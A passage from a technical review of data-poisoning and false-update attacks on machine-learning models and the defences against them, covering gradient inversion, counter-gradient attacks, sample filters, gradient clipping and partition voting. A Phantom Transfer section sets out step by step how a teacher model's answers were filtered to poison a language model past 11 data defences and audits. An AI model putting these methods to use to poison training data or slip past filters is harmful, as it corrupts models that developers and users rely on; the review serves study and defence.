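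This conclusion applies to attacks on overall accuracy. The same paper acknowledges that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor despite the best defences available at the time. The eight Reddit users who planted a backdoor by model replacement were also 0.01% of all users, the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for users sending false updates. However, the server in that attack combined updates with a plain mean. An attacker who wants one wrong answer needs to change the model far less than one who wants to lower its accuracy on everything. The later results in *Partner in Crime* also concern targeted attacks, so they limit the scope of the conclusion without contradicting it.

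Researchers also disagree about whether false updates are a realistic threat when the clients are companies. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider them impractical there, because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software. They tested only poisoned data in this setting, with 50 simulated organisations, and found no effect even under the plain mean. *Threats to Federated Learning* expects false updates to be more likely among businesses than among phone users, because businesses have the expertise and computing power. Companies also take part far more regularly than phones. One malicious hospital in a group of ten would have the same share of every round as the client that made the model classify a sandal as a sneaker.

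## Can poisoned data do everything a poisoned update can?

Belgoumri, Bouadjenek and colleagues note in *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) that a client that falsifies its updates can easily copy one that poisons its data, by training on the same data. The reverse is harder, because there may be no dataset from which honest training would produce the update the attacker wants to send, such as −2.9.

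The answer matters because far more people can supply data than can tamper with a client's software. If some dataset could always replace a false update, every attack that uses false updates would also threaten systems that accept only data. An attacker can also defend poisoned data more easily than a false update. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) point out in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* that a challenged attacker can hand over the whole dataset and prove that every computation followed the protocol.

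### Which gradients can data produce?

The simplest case is a client that computes one gradient per round and sends it to the server. Suppose the model has a single parameter θ and its loss on a sample x is max(θ, x). The derivative with respect to θ is 1 if θ is greater than x and 0 if θ is smaller. (At θ = x the function has a corner and no derivative.)

When θ is 0.5, an attacker who falsifies gradients can send any number, such as −3, which would make gradient descent raise θ. If the attacker can only choose x, each sample gives a gradient of 0 or 1. The average over any number of samples lies between 0 and 1, so no dataset can raise θ. If the server also rejects every x above 0.4, the only possible gradient is 1.

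*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, which shares three authors with *Winter Soldier*, describes the same nesting for neural networks. The largest set contains all vectors with one entry per parameter. The next set inside it contains the gradients that a network can produce from any list of numbers in place of an image, and the one inside that contains only the gradients from valid images, whose pixel values run from 0 to 255. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi add a still smaller set, the gradients that a client can produce by relabelling the images it already has. This set is finite because each image has only a few possible labels.

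A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. The convolutional network in the experiments of *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* has 1.6 million parameters, so its gradient is a vector of 1.6 million numbers. Changing the image can move that gradient over at most a 3,072-dimensional surface, much as varying one number traces out a curve in a room. One image can therefore reach almost none of the possible vectors. Several images give the attacker more freedom, since the server averages their gradients. About 520 images contain as many numbers as the network has parameters, so larger groups might be able to reach every vector, though this count doesn't prove that they can.

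Data also limit the length of a gradient. In a softmax classifier, the last-layer gradient of an image is (p − y)φ, and the length of p − y is at most √2. Valid pixel values also keep the features φ within bounds. An attacker can multiply a false update by 10²⁰, but no image has a gradient that large. To produce a gradient ten times as long in the same direction, a data poisoner needs roughly ten times as many samples, and the server must give them proportional weight. In federated averaging, a client takes many steps before it reports, which makes it harder to describe the set of updates that poisoned data can produce.

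### Exact limits for two simple models

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, worked out what data can do to some simple models. Least-squares regression predicts a number w·x from an input x and has the loss ½(w·x − y)², where y is the correct answer. The gradient of one sample is

(w·x − y) x.

If the attacker may use any numbers, a single sample can produce any gradient g. The attacker sets the input to x = g and the answer to y = w·g − 1, so the bracket equals 1 and the gradient is g.

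Logistic regression with two classes is more restrictive. For any sample, the product w·g of the current parameters and the gradient is never below about −0.28. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so poisoned samples can shrink the parameters as fast as the attacker likes but can enlarge them only slowly. Growth is slow because only samples that the model already classifies correctly enlarge the parameters, and the loss on such samples soon becomes almost flat.

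This limits where training can end. Training can settle at parameters w only if the gradients of the clean and poisoned samples cancel out there. Xu and colleagues' lower bound on the poison budget is based on this condition. Suppose that w·g averages 0.028 over the clean samples at the parameters the attacker wants. Each poison can lower the sum by at most 0.28, so the attacker needs at least one poison for every ten clean samples, whatever the poisons contain. If the clean average is negative, any share of poisons, however small, can be enough if their inputs can be arbitrarily large.

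Lu and colleagues confirmed this threshold on a toy problem with two inputs. Poisoned data lowered the accuracy of logistic regression from 100% to 0% only once the share of poisons reached the calculated value. For neural networks, the calculation gives only the minimum share an attack needs, and a larger share may still fail.

Lu and colleagues also compared poisoned data with overwriting the parameters directly. On MNIST, their earlier attack with 3% poisoned data changed the parameters of a convolutional network by 74% of their original size, but accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.0%. When they overwrote the parameters and limited the change to 50%, accuracy fell to 73.2%. The poisoned data had moved the parameters further, but in a much less harmful direction. Poor optimisation may explain part of the gap, since they later built stronger data attacks by first choosing harmful parameters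 and then crafting poisons whose gradients cancel the clean data's gradients at those parameters.

### When some dataset can replace false gradients

Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that data can match false gradients in *personalised federated learning*, where every user keeps a model of their own. User n has data Dₙ and a local model θₙ, and all users share a global model ρ. Together they minimise

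Σₙ Lₙ(θₙ, Dₙ) + λ Σₙ ‖ρ − θₙ‖².

The first sum measures how well each local model fits its user's data. The second keeps the local models close to the global one, and λ sets how strongly. In each round, the server sends out ρ, every user updates their local model, and each returns the gradient of their part of the second sum,

2λ(ρ − θₙ).

This arrangement removes the obstacle from the max example. The user's data affect the gradient only through the local model θₙ, and the gradient equals any chosen vector g when θₙ = ρ − g/(2λ). The attacker only needs a dataset that makes the user learn this model.

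The theorem has three main conditions:

- Every user's loss is convex, so that it has no separate valleys in which training could get stuck.
- A user who supplies enough data generated by some model gets a local model as close to it as desired, whatever data the others supply. Farhadkhani and colleagues call this local PAC* learning; *recovery* is a simpler name.
- The false gradients converge, meaning that they settle down to a fixed vector as training continues.

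With a constant learning rate, such false gradients can then bring the global model to a chosen target if and only if, for every margin of error, some dataset brings it within that margin of the target. The theorem also holds for some other measures of the distance between the local and global models.

Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that linear and logistic regression have the recovery property under mild assumptions about the inputs. Both methods sum the loss over a user's samples instead of averaging it, so the influence of the user's data on the local model grows with the number of samples and eventually outweighs that of the global model.

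### From a false gradient to a dataset

The proof uses an intermediate attack, the *model attack*, in which the attacker fixes a false local model and otherwise follows the protocol. For example, nine of the ten clients from the scaling example are honest and have so much data that their local models stay at +0.1, while the tenth, the attacker, wants the global model to end at −0.2. With λ = ½, each client sends ρ − θₙ.

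1. At ρ = −0.2, each honest user sends −0.3, and together they send −2.7. To hold the global model there, an attacker who falsifies gradients has to end up sending +2.7.
2. A user whose local model is −2.9 sends the same gradient honestly, since −0.2 − (−2.9) = 2.7. The attacker can therefore replace the false gradients with a fixed local model of −2.9. Because the losses are convex, training ends at the point where the gradients cancel.
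3. The attacker makes up data that a model of −2.9 would generate. If the model predicts θx, these are inputs x with the answers −2.9x. With 100 samples at x = 1, the attacker's local model settles at −2.87 and the global model at −0.197. More samples bring both closer to their targets.

In linear regression, the attacker can exaggerate the answer instead of adding samples. Here, one sample with x = 1 and the answer −5.6 gives a local model of −2.9, because the local model ends up halfway between that answer and the global model. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that a single sample is always enough for linear regression with the squared distance. With many users, that sample's input and answer become so large that a simple outlier check could find it, but the attacker can spread the effect over many samples with ordinary-sized inputs.

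The theorem guarantees that a suitable dataset exists, but to find it the attacker has to know how the honest users' gradients behave near the target. Convergence matters because the construction uses only the final false gradient. A fixed dataset can't reproduce an attack that keeps changing direction, and the theorem doesn't cover attacks that rely on one well-timed update, such as model replacement.

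### Teaching a model to misread every digit

Farhadkhani and colleagues designed the *counter-gradient attack* to obtain the final gradient in practice. The attacker works out the sum of all gradients from the last change in the global model and subtracts their own. They assume that the others will send the same total again, and send the gradient that would then move the global model to the target. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that, for the squared distance, this attack reaches the target if the learning rate is small enough.

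They tested the attack on MNIST with ten honest users, who had 6,000 images each. The target was a model that classifies every digit as the next one up, and 9 as 0. False gradients made the global model adopt this relabelling. The attack failed when the system replaced the squared distance with the plain distance ‖ρ − θₙ‖, which limits the length of every user's gradient to λ.

Against the squared distance, 2,000 poisoned images had the same effect as the false gradients, although the honest users had 60,000 images between them. The attacker generated random images instead of drawing digits, moved them close to the boundary where the false local model gives the labels equal probability, and used that model to label them. Images near the boundary provide the most information about where it lies, so the attacker needs fewer of them. Some of their pixel values were outside the valid range. A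 version with only valid values was equally effective but needed far more images.

Farhadkhani and colleagues conclude, contrary to Shejwalkar and colleagues, that false gradients are a realistic threat, because an attacker can achieve the same result by supplying data. This equivalence also lets them apply known limits on robust aggregation to poisoned data. If F of N users are malicious, no algorithm can guarantee that the distance between the global model and the average honest model will be less than F/(N − F) times the largest distance between two honest users' models. With one malicious user among ten, this limit is one ninth of that largest distance.

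These conclusions depend on the theorem's conditions, which later summaries sometimes leave out. Belgoumri and colleagues, for example, write that the result makes the two types of attack equivalent, without mentioning convexity or recovery. Deep networks lack both, and recovery fails because different parameters can compute the same function. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their connections, changes the list of parameters without changing any predictions, so the learner cannot determine from any amount of data which of the two lists the attacker intended.

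The theorem essentially still applies if the victim freezes all layers except the last, as in transfer learning. The attacker then needs images with prescribed feature vectors, which Farhadkhani and colleagues suggest a generative network could produce in some applications. Their test on the last layer of a CIFAR-10 network succeeded, but it used the false gradients of the counter-gradient attack, not poisoned images. In the sandal experiment, 1,000 mislabelled copies failed where a scaled update succeeded. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the experiment used ordinary federated learning, which corresponds to an infinitely large λ, and trained every layer of the network.

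### Turning false gradients into images

For deep networks in which all layers learn, the best evidence is experimental. Attackers who falsify gradients usually compute a new one at every training step, whereas poisoners craft their samples once. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* removes this difference by giving both attackers the same opportunities. Each attacker knows the network's current parameters and has extra images from the same source as the training data. At every step, each contributes a fixed share of the mini-batch, one as malicious gradients and the other as malicious labelled images.

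The image attacker works by *gradient inversion*, a technique from privacy research that reconstructs a private image from the gradient it produced. At each training step, the attack runs as follows:

1. The attacker uses the extra images to estimate the honest gradient and computes from it the false gradient they would like to send.
2. They compare this with the gradient that their current poisons would produce.
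3. They change the poisons' pixels to bring the two gradients closer together, cut off any value outside the valid range, and repeat.
4. They add the finished poisons to the mini-batch, and the network takes its step.

In the privacy setting, a solution must exist because an image produced the gradient. A false gradient doesn't come from an image, so the attacker may only be able to approximate it. Gradient matching is closer to the privacy setting because it imitates the gradient of a real photograph with a wrong label.

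The researchers inverted three kinds of false gradient. *Gradient ascent* makes the average gradient point away from the honest one, so that training increases the loss. The *orthogonal* attack makes the average perpendicular to the honest gradient, which should stall training. The third, *Little Is Enough*, hides its shift within the spread of honest gradients, and the researchers adjusted the size of the shift at every step to maximize its effect.

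When the attacker sent false gradients directly, 1% of the contributions was enough to ruin the CIFAR-10 network. Under plain averaging, its best accuracy at any point in training was about 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes. All three attacks did this with both the SGD and Adam optimisers.

When 1% of the images were poisoned and the network was trained with SGD, gradient ascent and the orthogonal attack slowed training slightly at most. The inverted version of Little Is Enough made training diverge in three of four runs, using only images with valid pixel values. The researchers describe this as the first data-poisoning attack to reduce a neural network's accuracy to chance by poisoning only a minority of samples. Four runs are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely, but they show that poisoned images can sometimes do as much damage as false gradients.

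Under Adam, no data attack on this network did nearly as much damage as false gradients sent directly. Without poisoning, the network reached its best accuracy, 67.1%, after four epochs. With 1% poisoned images, it reached 66.3–66.4% after five or six epochs. With 20%, it still reached 61–63%, but needed 17 to 34 epochs. Adam rescales the averaged gradient, so a few poisons can't make training diverge as abruptly as under SGD. But the false gradients succeeded despite this rescaling, so they had some harmful property that the poisoned images failed to reproduce.

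With the same images, a small vision transformer trained with Adam was also harder to attack than the convolutional network trained with SGD. Gradient ascent and the orthogonal attack reduced the transformer's accuracy to chance when the share of poisons was high enough, while Little Is Enough only slowed training.

### Tighter limits and Multi-Krum

The researchers repeated the SGD experiment with poisons that could be any numbers, any valid image, or only images very close to real ones. The attack became less effective with each tighter limit, as expected, since each one left the attacker fewer options. Under the strictest limit, as the paper defines it, the changes to all 3,072 values in an image could total at most 32 on the 255-point scale. This is much stricter than a perturbation bound of 8, which applies to each value separately. Early stopping, in which the victim keeps an earlier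 version of the network, also limited the damage.

They then replaced plain averaging with Multi-Krum, which discards gradients that lie far from the others. They applied it to the gradients of individual samples instead of whole clients and set it to tolerate 10% malicious contributions. The table shows the network's best accuracy when the attacker sent false gradients directly, and the share of poisoned images that Multi-Krum let through when the attacker sent images instead.

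| Malicious share | Accuracy, gradient ascent sent directly | Accuracy, Little Is Enough sent directly | Images let through, gradient ascent | Images let through, Little Is Enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65.1% | 41.7% | 0% | 92% |
| 5% | 63.2% | 15.0% | 0.02% | 91% |
| 10% | 33.7% | 10.4% | 0.2% | 97% |
| 20% | 10.1% | 9.9% | 91% | 87% |

Below the tolerance of 10%, Multi-Krum removed nearly all gradient-ascent images but let through more than 90% of those imitating Little Is Enough. The imitations therefore shared the property that makes the original attack hard to filter. With 5% of the samples poisoned, they also greatly reduced the network's accuracy. However, images that often got past the filter didn't always cause large losses of accuracy.

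The December 2025 version of *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* describes its attacker as a worst case. The attacker reads the parameters and submits new images at every step, which a federated client can do but an outsider can't in ordinary centralised training. The attack is most relevant where a client can choose its data but has to prove that it computed the update correctly.

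### Imitating false gradients with labels alone

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's attack stays within the smallest of the nested sets. They chose label flips using a rule designed to attack plain averaging, but also tested it on a two-layer network with the median and the trimmed mean. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the loss of accuracy approached that caused by the Little Is Enough attack.

They suggest that label flips survive these aggregation rules because each poisoned gradient still comes from a real image with a permitted label, so it tends to stay near the honest gradients. If so, the limits on data would help the attacker here, since real images with a few wrong labels may blend in without the care needed to disguise an arbitrary vector.

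The comparison probably makes false gradients look weaker than they are. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi always shifted them by three standard deviations, while Baruch and colleagues used smaller shifts to avoid the filters. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's trimmed mean discarded the highest and lowest 10% of values for each parameter. If fewer than 10% of the clients are malicious, it would usually discard values three standard deviations from the average.

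The two attackers' budgets were also measured differently. With a budget of 10%, the gradient attacker controlled 10% of the clients, while the label attacker could flip 10% of the labels. A label attacker who flips half the labels they control needs access to 20% of the data to use the whole budget, and having more samples to choose from helps them.

### One photograph and one chance to craft

These results don't show whether clean-label poisons crafted once can work as well as false updates against one target sample when the victim trains a network from scratch, as in the otter example. The table compares the conditions.

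| Work | Model | When the attacker chooses the poisons | What the attacker may change | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farhadkhani and colleagues | Convex, with a local model for each user | Once | Images and labels | A chosen global model |
| *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* | Deep network | At every step | Images and labels | Low accuracy |
| El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi | Softmax regression and a small network | At every round | Labels | Low accuracy |
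| Geiping and colleagues | Deep network trained from scratch | Once | Images, within a perturbation bound | A wrong label for one target sample |

An attacker with a single target needs only one false update, the gradient of the otter photograph labelled "dog". A valid image with a wrong label produces exactly this gradient. Geiping and colleagues show that correctly labelled images can often imitate its direction well enough for the attack to work, even though they can't imitate most other vectors.

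For a single target, false updates may therefore help the attacker more by allowing a larger update than by allowing a better direction. In the sandal experiment, the poisoned client's data already provided the right direction, but only the attacker who scaled up the update changed the prediction.

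## Do defences against one kind of attack stop the others?

A defender's options depend on what they can see. A company that trains a network on its own machines can inspect the training samples, each sample's gradient and the finished model. A federated server receives only updates, so it can't filter samples. With secure aggregation, it sees only the sum of the updates, so it also can't use the trimmed mean or Krum, which compare individual updates. Someone who downloads a trained model can examine only the model.

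Each kind of attack is also easiest to notice at a different point. Anyone who checks labels will spot an otter labelled "dog", but not a crafted image of a labrador, because its "dog" label is correct. A scaled update may stand out among other updates even when the client's data are clean.

### Filtering the samples

Most sample filters compare images by the features a network computes from them. *Deep k-NN* finds the k nearest neighbours of a training image in feature space and removes the image if its label differs from the most common label among them. A labrador image made by feature collision has otters as its nearest neighbours, so the filter removes it. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) write in *SAGE* that this filter offers no advantage when attackers change labels. That seems too pessimistic for small attacks, because a single otter labelled "dog" would also have neighbours labelled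 "otter". The filter would fail only if the attacker relabelled most of those neighbours too.

Gradient matching is harder to filter because its poisons don't have to share the target's features in the last layer. In *Have You Poisoned My Data?*, De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024) therefore compare images at many depths of a pretrained network. For each image, they record the mean and variance of the signals at every batch-normalisation layer, which rescales the signals passing through it. They do the same for each class as a whole and remove any image that is closer to another class than to its own. They assume the attacker knows the training data, the training procedure and the feature layers. They report that most of the poisons their filter misses don't change the trained model's decisions.

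Han and colleagues assume that the defender has already identified a few poisons. In their CIFAR-10 tests, an expert has verified 22 training images: two clean ones from each class and two poisons. A network trained on a different dataset computes the features zᵢ of every training image i, and the filter estimates the probability that the image is a poison as

ĝᵢ = Σⱼ exp(τ cos(zᵢ, zⱼ)) gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ cos(zᵢ, zⱼ)).

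The sums run over the 22 verified images, gⱼ is 1 for a poison and 0 for a clean image, and τ sets how much the most similar images dominate. The filter removes image i if the result is at least 0.5.

The table shows how this filter and three others performed against gradient matching with 500 poisons and a perturbation bound of 16. The victim trained a ResNet-18 from scratch, and each success rate comes from 20 attempts. EPIC drops images whose gradients are isolated from the rest during training. Meta-Sift ranks images by how clean they appear, and in this test it removed the 1,000 lowest-ranked.

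| Filter | Attack success rate | Images removed | Poisons among them | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 0 | 0 | 94.9% |
| SAGE | 5% | 897 | 480 | 89.9% |
| Deep k-NN | 10% | 225 | 39 | 90.1% |
| Meta-Sift | 40% | 1,000 | 51 | 89.5% |
| EPIC | 5% | 20,174 | 60 | 87.9% |

SAGE found nearly all the poisons, while EPIC discarded 40% of the dataset to bring the attack's success rate down to the same level. The undefended network in the first row may not be a fair baseline. Deep k-NN left 461 of the 500 poisons in place, yet the attack's success rate fell from 95% to 10%. In Xu and colleagues' tests on dogs, gradient matching still worked in most attempts with only 250 poisons. Deep k-NN may have removed the most effective poisons, but that wouldn't explain why accuracy fell by almost five points when the filter removed only 225 images. The networks with and without a filter probably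 differed in some other part of their training, so the four filters are easier to compare with each other than with the undefended network.

With frozen features, SAGE reduced the success rate of Bullseye Polytope from 100% to 0% at the same perturbation bound, with a much smaller accuracy loss of less than one point. On TinyImageNet, it found only half of the 250 poisons, and the attack succeeded in two of 20 attempts instead of six.

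Finding the first two poisons may take a lot of work. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional inspectors missed more than 86% of poisons of this kind. If 1% of the training images are poisoned, a perfect inspector would have to examine 200 random images on average to find two poisons, and one who misses 86% would have to examine about 1,400.

Filters that stop attacks on a single target can be weaker against backdoors. The SAGE filter reduced the success rates of four clean-label backdoors from about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%. Another filter, Activation Clustering, reduced the success rate of one of these backdoors from 91% to 4% but left a second at 89%.

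Han and colleagues didn't test an attacker who adapts to their filter. They suggest that such an attacker could make the poisons less similar, so that knowing two of them would reveal little about the rest. Results against attackers who don't adapt can be misleading. Random shifts and crops, for example, stopped most gradient-matching attacks until the attacker crafted the poisons under the same augmentation.

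### Phantom Transfer

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, describe an attack on language models that they say survived 11 defences applied to the training data. It builds on *subliminal learning*, in which a model acquires another model's preferences by training on its answers, even when those answers concern unrelated subjects. The attack runs as follows:

1. The attacker instructs a "teacher" model to love some entity, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, and to answer concisely.
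2. The teacher answers prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of about 52,000 instructions.
3. The attacker deletes every answer that matches one of about 100 text patterns associated with the entity. The attacker also deletes any answer that another model, GPT-5.1-mini, rates as favourable to the entity.
4. The victim fine-tunes a different model on the remaining answers.

Draganov and colleagues measured success by asking the victim's model 50 variants of a request to name its favourite member of some category. After a control that deleted 10% of the training answers at random, GPT-4.1 named Reagan 80% of the time. A filter based on GPT-5.1-mini, given a full description of the attack, lowered this to 64%, and having GPT-5.1-mini reword every training answer lowered it to 60%. Models trained on clean answers almost never named Reagan.

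The filter with the full description flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned answers, partly because the attacker had already used the same model to delete suspicious answers in step 3. The attacker had therefore adapted to this defence, so the test is more demanding than those of the image filters.

The claim that all the defences failed is somewhat too strong. The 11 defences appear to include the random deletion, which was only a control. Rewording reduced mentions of Reagan by the smaller GPT-4.1 mini from 78% to 24%, more than the "marginal" reduction Draganov and colleagues describe. A classifier trained on known poisons for the same entities reduced mentions of Stalin to zero but didn't stop the attacks for the other three entities.

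Unlike in gradient-crafted poisoning, the attacker in Phantom Transfer doesn't optimise individual samples. The attacker writes the answers as well as selecting them, and shifts a general preference instead of one prediction. By default, every sample in the dataset is a poison. When the researchers mixed in clean answers, success depended on the percentage of poisons, not their number. The attack worked about as well with 2,000 poisons among 5,000 samples as with 4,000 among 10,000.

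Phantom Transfer shows that deleting suspicious samples can fail when the attacker spreads a weak signal across the whole dataset, because a filter that removes 6% of the samples leaves the other 94% poisoned. It doesn't show that filters must miss 500 crafted images among 50,000, where the defender can compare them with the clean majority. Checking where a dataset came from might work better against Phantom Transfer than filtering its contents.

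### Clipping gradients and adding noise

A defender who controls training can limit the influence of every sample without deciding which ones are suspicious. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, tried this with a training method designed for privacy. At each step, the method shortens any sample's gradient that is longer than a limit C, then adds random noise to the sum of the gradients. The shortening, called *clipping*, limits the influence of each sample in the same way that norm bounding limits the influence of each client.

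Suppose 99 clean samples each contribute −0.1 to the gradient of one parameter and a poison contributes +10. The sum is +0.1, so the single poison reverses the direction of the step. If each sample's contribution is limited to a magnitude of 1, the sum is −8.9 and the step goes the right way. The attacker would then need about ten poisons to reverse it.

In tests on Fashion-MNIST, Hong and colleagues found that poisons had longer gradients than clean samples, and that these gradients pointed in a different direction. This is expected once a network fits the clean samples well, because the gradient contains the factor p − y, the prediction minus the label, which is then small for clean samples. It stays large for a sample whose label was flipped or whose features resemble those of another class. But for images with a small added patch, the difference between poisoned and clean gradients mostly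 disappeared as the network learned to recognise the patch.

Hong and colleagues found that clipping helped against randomly mislabelled samples but not against a stronger untargeted attack with crafted samples. They trained logistic regression to distinguish dresses from coats. Adding mislabelled samples equal to 40% of the clean data lowered accuracy by 2.8% of its original value without clipping and by 1.1% with a clipping limit of 4. The crafted samples lowered accuracy by 17.8% without clipping and by 21.7% with a limit of 2, and no limit they tried reduced the damage. Adding noise didn't improve on clipping alone against either attack.

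Hong and colleagues report that the defence stopped single-target feature collision attacks that used one poison, and forced the attacker to use more poisons when several were available. Both feature collision and random label flipping predate the defence, and an attacker who expects clipping could craft more poisons with shorter gradients.

With enough noise, the same training method provides *differential privacy*, a guarantee that no single sample can change the outcome much. In its simplest form, the guarantee is that adding or removing one sample changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^κ, where a smaller κ means stronger privacy. For m samples, the factor is e^(mκ). Suppose clean training makes the network label the otter "dog" 1% of the time, and κ is 1. One added poison can raise this to at most 2.7%, and two can raise it to at most 7.4%. With five, the bound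 exceeds 100%, so it no longer limits the attack.

Strong privacy often greatly reduces accuracy. Hong and colleagues considered only noise levels that lowered accuracy by no more than 10%, and the defence helped even in settings without a meaningful privacy guarantee. Its success in their tests therefore doesn't follow from the theory of differential privacy.

### Counting votes

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) obtained a guarantee for neural networks with the kind of majority vote that Gao and colleagues used in their proofs. A fixed formula assigns each training sample to one of k groups based only on the sample itself, and the defender trains one network on each group.

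Suppose there are 50 networks, of which 30 label the target photograph "otter", 12 label it "dog" and eight choose other labels. Inserting a poison changes only one group, so it can change at most one vote. At worst, a vote moves from "otter" to "dog" and the lead shrinks by two. After eight insertions, "otter" still wins by 22 to 20. After nine, the vote is tied at 21, and the outcome depends on the rule for breaking ties. If n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the leading label and its closest rival, the prediction is safe against

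⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2⌋

insertions or deletions, where t is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

An altered sample counts as two changes, because the attacker removes the original from one group and may place the new version in another. A guarantee against eight insertions therefore covers only four altered labrador images. The guarantee holds regardless of what the attacker knows or how they computed the poisons, so no adaptive attack within that limit can defeat it.

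Levine and Feizi also designed a version for label flips. It assigns samples to groups by their content alone, so a flipped label affects only one group. The networks can also share features learned from all the unlabelled images. The table shows how many changes the guarantee covers for at least half of the test images.

| Dataset | Changes covered | Networks | Accuracy | Number of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
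| MNIST | Insertions or deletions | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| CIFAR-10 | Insertions or deletions | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Insertions or deletions | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Label flips | 50 | 90.9% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | Label flips | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |

On CIFAR-10, the general guarantee covers four altered images, or 0.008% of the training set, while most gradient-matching experiments alter 500. The attack might still fail with more than four, but the proof doesn't cover that case. Accuracy is low because each of the 50 networks trains on only about 1,000 images. Using more networks allows larger voting leads, but each network then has less data and makes more mistakes. If a conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is correct and the individual networks learn as efficiently as possible from their data, no defence can improve on the method by more than a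 constant factor.

The stronger guarantee against label flips doesn't apply to crafted poisons, because it assumes that the images are intact. All the networks share features learned from those images, so a single altered image could affect every vote. The general guarantee covers both crafted poisons and label flips. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) says the general guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger wouldn't work on a model trained without poisons.

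The counting argument would also work for clients. If a server trained separate models on separate groups of clients, a malicious client could change only one model's vote, even if it multiplied its update by 10²⁰. But each model would then learn from fewer clients.

### When the plain mean beats robust rules

A robust aggregation rule can miss poisoned data if the resulting update lies close to the others, as Multi-Krum missed many of the inverted gradients. When clients hold very different data, the outlier may instead be an honest client's update.

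Suppose only one of ten clients has pictures of otters. For a parameter that matters mainly for otters, this client sends +0.9 and the other eight honest clients send 0. The tenth client has flipped labels, but they don't affect this parameter, so it also sends 0. The plain mean is 0.09, close to the honest clients' average of 0.1. A trimmed mean that discards the highest and lowest values gives 0, because it removes the otter client's contribution. The trimmed mean therefore prevents the model from learning about otters through this parameter.

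Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, analysed this effect for a server that combines gradients from all clients at every step. Their result depends on three quantities:

- δ is the share of clients with poisoned labels.
- ξ is the largest distance between one honest client's gradient and the average honest gradient. It grows as the clients' data become more different.
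- A is the largest distance between a poisoned client's gradient and the same average.

The error measures how far training ends from a point where the average honest gradient is zero. After long training, the remaining error under the plain mean is at most proportional to δ²A², where A measures how far the poisoned clients are from the honest average. Under a robust rule, it is at most proportional to ρ²ξ², where ρ depends on the rule and on δ, and ξ measures how much the honest clients differ from one another.

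In softmax regression, the features limit the length of every gradient, so label flips can't make A arbitrarily large, as false updates can. If each honest client holds a single class that no other honest client has, A is at most of the same order as ξ. The mean's error is then proportional to δ²ξ², and Peng and colleagues prove that no rule that treats clients alike can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The corresponding bound for the trimmed mean is δ²ξ²/(1 − 2δ)², which becomes very large as the poisoned share δ approaches one half.

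When few clients are poisoned, the two bounds are of the same order, so the theory doesn't show that the mean should do better. The evidence for that comes from experiments by Peng and colleagues with ten clients, one of which had flipped labels. They trained softmax regression and a small network on MNIST, and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. When each client held one class, the mean gave the highest accuracy in all three cases, though every rule did worse than training without an attack. One reason is that the poisoned client held all the images of its class, so no other client could supply those images with the right label.

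When data was spread evenly across clients, the mean lost its advantage. For softmax regression, its accuracy was visibly lower than that of the robust rules, and for the neural networks most rules performed about equally well. In another test, Peng and colleagues varied how much the clients' data differed and the share of labels that the poisoned client flipped. With the most uneven data, the mean performed best at every share, even when no labels were flipped. Part of its advantage therefore comes from the harm that robust rules do to training on uneven data even without an attack.

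These results concern overall accuracy, so they don't show which rule best protects a single target sample. They also assume that the poisoned client computes its gradients honestly. A server that uses the plain mean because it handles label flips well has no protection against a client that scales its update. Robust rules offer some protection against scaling, but may discard updates from honest clients with unusual data. The choice of rule depends on whether clients can falsify their updates, which the server usually can't determine from the updates.

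### Checking the finished model

Draganov and colleagues also examined models after training. Petri, a program in which one language model questions another, barely distinguished the poisoned models from a clean one. Direct questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" raised suspicion in 100% of the tests of a model with a preference for Reagan, but also in 30% of the tests of a clean model. These questions were much less effective when the preference appeared only after a trigger phrase.

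An auditor can look for poisoning in a language model by asking open questions, without knowing which entity the attacker chose. Poisoning is harder to detect in an image classifier with one poisoned target, because the classifier's accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changes. The auditor would have to test the targeted otter photograph itself and know that it shows an otter.

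## Why are published results hard to compare, and what would a fair comparison require?

Published figures exist for all three kinds of attack on the same dataset, CIFAR-10. The table shows one result for each, without any defence.

| Attack | Result | Budget | What the attacker knows | When the attacker acts | Training | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafted samples (Xu and colleagues) | Airplanes receive the poison class in 79% of trials | 1% of the training images | Training data, architecture and training procedure | Once, before training | One ResNet-18, trained centrally from scratch | None |
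| Label flipping (Tolpegin and colleagues) | Recall for dogs falls by 25 percentage points | 20% of the clients, with all their dogs relabelled | The data on the malicious clients | Once, before training | 50 clients, five per round | None (plain mean) |
| False updates (Shejwalkar and colleagues) | Overall accuracy falls from 86.6% to 82.9% | 0.01% of the clients | The current global model | Whenever the server picks a malicious client | 1,000 clients, a small share per round | None (plain mean) |

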